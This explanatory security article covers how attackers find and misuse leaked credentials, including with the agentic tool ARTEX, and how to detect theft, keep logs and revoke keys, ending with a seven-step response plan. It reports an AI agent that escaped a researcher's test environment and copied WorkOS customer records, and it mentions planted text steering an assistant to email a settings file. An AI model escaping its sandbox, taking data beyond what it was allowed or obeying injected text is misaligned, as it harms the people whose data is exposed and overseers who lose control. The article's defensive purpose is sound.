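Attackers now also use agents to search for keys. ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX's author published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026 and later withdrew the code, but by then more than 12,000 copies existed, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about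 ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used it.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. GitGuardian describes the fastest case in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026). In five minutes, an agent found a secret in public code, signed in to a company's Microsoft cloud account as the application that owned it, and began copying data from the company's store of secrets. Some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, and the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later.

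Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributed this case to agentic tools in general, while GitGuardian links it to ARTEX.

GitGuardian also ran its own test, giving an ARTEX agent a simulated repository containing nine credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when the instructions didn't mention credentials. The model refused to use the keys, so the test measured only the search.

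### What thieves do with the key

Some thieves use stolen keys to sell computing power, which Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls token jacking. The thief usually supplies a stolen API key for an AI model to a transfer station, a reseller that offers access to models well below the official price. The reseller's software forwards each customer's request to the model's provider using one of its stolen keys. Many providers set no limit on use and send the bill later, so the key's owner may notice nothing for weeks.

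In cases Unit 42 investigated, resellers used exposed keys within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Business Standard describes losses of millions, more than Unit 42's account supports. Okta lists bills of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000 from stolen AI access, and the largest may be one of Unit 42's cases. People report such bills because they are shocking, so the figures are a poor guide to the typical loss.

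A spending limit would have reduced all three bills. But a thief who takes over a developer's whole account can remove the limit, switch off the alerts and create new keys. The limit is safer if changing it requires a different account.

Other thieves use the first credential to reach more systems. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's investigations from July 2025 to June 2026, attackers collected further credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an attack at the security company Barracuda that started with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. It also summarises an AWS report on a campaign in which attackers used stolen AI keys to cover the cost of searching for more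 keys.

Credential thieves can also destroy data. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who spent about 15 hours exploring a company's cloud account with one application's credentials. The attacker then used a second application's credentials to delete most of the storage accounts they targeted, which took about seven minutes. One application's secret had appeared in a public GitHub issue, though Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker got it there.

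### Why the calls look normal

Many security alarms react to failed sign-ins, so a thief with a working key doesn't trigger them. The log records a valid request from an approved application, as it would if the rightful user had made it. Microsoft describes the same difficulty inside AI systems, where a malicious program requests credentials from the cloud platform just as a legitimate one does, and the log records only a routine call.

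Agents make misuse harder to detect because their normal behaviour varies. When accounting software runs the same report every night, any other request stands out. The furniture company's assistant might read three customer records on Monday and 400 on Tuesday because the manager asked which customers had stopped ordering. An alarm strict enough to catch a small theft will also go off for legitimate requests like this one.

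| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A new network address or region | Someone is using a copied credential elsewhere | Planted text that misuses the assistant from its usual address |
| Bulk queries | Someone is copying a whole table | A thief who takes a few records a day |
| An unusual order of calls | Someone is exploring what the credential can open | A thief who already knows which records to request |
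| Use of a decoy key | Someone has copied the place where the decoy was | A thief who never saw the decoy |

WWT, an IT services company, recommends an alert when an application signs in from two distant regions within minutes. This alert works best for an application that always runs in one place. Blocking the suspicious address achieves little, because the attacker's software can move to another.

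To detect suspicious sequences of calls, Microsoft advises looking for one application that requests access to several cloud services in a short time, or one source that signs in as several applications, according to Help Net Security. If an assistant normally looks up a supplier and then pays it, listing every table in the database first would be unusual. ARTEX agents also try many variations of a request quickly, which leaves a burst of mixed errors and successes in the log.

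Decoy keys produce far fewer false alarms. No genuine program has a reason to use one, so a single attempt is strong evidence that somebody has copied the file containing it. Thieves often test keys immediately, so the warning can arrive while the attack is still under way. A decoy in the manager's settings file would also help detect an attack in which planted text makes the assistant email the file to a stranger, if the stranger tries the key. It wouldn't help with the invoice fraud, where nobody copies a key.

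### Logs to keep before anything happens

The company needs records from at least three places, because no single one shows the whole event. The identity provider records sign-ins and newly approved applications. Each service records what an application read or changed. The assistant's software records the tool calls and the text that came before them. WWT stresses that an agent's tool calls don't appear in the identity provider's log, so an investigator has to match the records by time and application.

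A useful log entry contains more than the application's name. According to Microsoft, the log of its secret store includes the caller's network address, the identity it used, the operation and the exact request. An investigator can use the request to identify which secret somebody read and replace that one first. The company should also keep its logs long enough to trace an attack back to its start. The attackers who stole the Drift tokens had entered Salesloft's systems about five months before anyone discovered the theft, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have done this.

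### How WorkOS found its intruder

WorkOS, a login software company, discovered a break-in because the intruder copied data in bulk. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) gives the company's timeline. The intruder first entered an internal sales tool on 25 October 2026 and copied the records on 30 October. WorkOS noticed an unusually high number of queries to its customer database that day, traced them to the tool and closed it to the public. The copying had already finished when an employee noticed, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

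WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The researcher, who had been evaluating ARTEX, came forward and said that the data had been deleted and that nobody else had received it. An outside firm matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs, but nobody has published how the agent escaped.

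Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* explains that the tool accepted a guessable credential meant for development, not a leaked one. The tool was also open to the internet and did not limit the number of requests. WorkOS's automatic monitoring missed the activity, but a person noticed the volume. An alert on the number of records per hour might have gone off during the copying, and a request limit would have slowed the copying down, but neither would necessarily have caught the access on 25 October.

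Fadilpašić (2026), in *A single entry point can rapidly expand to greater enterprise impacts*, reports that in July 2026 Microsoft introduced better visibility, detection and governance in its products for applications connected through OAuth. The changes respond to attacks by ShinyHunters, the group that reportedly took Gainsight's data. Monitoring connected applications is sensible because thefts like that one may not set off a sign-in alarm. Published results don't yet show how many thefts the changes catch.

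### Cancelling the credential itself

People who suspect a break-in often change their password first. This may not stop a thief who holds a refresh token, because OAuth keeps an application's access separate from the user's password. Some providers cancel refresh tokens when the password changes, but others leave them working.

A browser also keeps a session token after the user signs in, so she doesn't have to enter her password on every page. A thief who copies the token can skip both the password and the second factor. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports thousands of unexpired session tokens in data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The manager therefore has to end her open sessions as well as disconnect the assistant.

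| Where | What to cancel | What a thief could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | The API key and any key created since the leak | Make payments and refunds |
| Email, storage and database providers | The assistant's connection, with its refresh and access tokens | Keep obtaining new access tokens |
| The company's identity provider | The manager's open sessions | Connect a new application in her name |
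| The assistant's vendor, if thieves broke in there | The vendor's own secret and its stored tokens | Use the next set of tokens too |
| Model provider | The API key that pays for the model | Run models at the company's expense |

The company can't do everything in the fourth row itself, because only the vendor can replace its own secret. Removing the assistant from the office computer doesn't cancel any of these credentials. Even after the company revokes a connection, a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time may accept an existing access token until it expires.

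Deleting a key from a code repository doesn't cancel it. Git, which stores the code on GitHub, keeps every earlier version, so the key remains in the history. In GitGuardian's test, the agent recovered an AWS key that the developer had removed in the next change. Erasing the history doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. Thomas notes in *Cinq minutes pour voler des données* that GitHub recommends renewing an exposed credential immediately and that cleaning the history is no substitute.

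### Why old keys still work

Thieves can try a leaked key in seconds, but most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

A leaked key may stay active because its owner doesn't know about the leak or fears breaking something. GitGuardian advises companies to find out which programs depend on a key before replacing it, because cancelling it can stop a live system. A company can create a second key, move its software over and then cancel the first, but a thief can use the first key until it is cancelled. Microsoft and GitGuardian both recommend replacing any publicly exposed secret without waiting for proof of misuse, starting with those that give the most access. If a leaked key can move money, cancelling it immediately usually does less harm than leaving it active, even if payments stop for an hour.

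Attackers have returned when stolen credentials were not replaced promptly. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that attackers planted malicious code in 73 of Microsoft's repositories that year. Two outside organisations say the attackers reused credentials stolen about a month earlier, which Microsoft had allegedly not replaced.

### The furniture company's first day

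The manager has put a decoy key beside the payment key in the settings file. When she receives an alert that somebody has tried the decoy from an unfamiliar address, she acts without waiting to see whether money is missing, because the thief probably has the whole file.

1. She cancels the payment key on the payment service's website, then stops any scheduled payments and refunds that she doesn't recognise. This comes first because a payment may be impossible to reverse.
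2. She pauses the assistant. Until she knows how the file got out, planted text or a malicious skill may still be directing it.
3. She disconnects the assistant in the settings of the email, storage and database providers, ends her own sessions and changes her password. The file held only the payment key, but a program that could read it may have reached the rest.
4. She saves the logs from each service and the assistant's conversation history before anyone reinstalls the computer or clears a folder.
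5. She searches the logs back to the day the payment key went into the file, or as far as they go. She looks for bulk reads and unfamiliar addresses, and for anything a thief could have left behind, such as new keys, users or email forwarding rules. She also compares suppliers' bank details with old invoices and phones any supplier whose details have changed.
6. She finds out how the thief got the file. If the assistant sent it, she deletes the message that contained the planted text and any note the assistant saved from it. If a malicious program took the file, she has the computer wiped.
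7. Only then does she create new credentials, with narrower permissions and a broker to hold the payment key. She puts a new decoy in the old file and tells customers and suppliers whose records the thief read.
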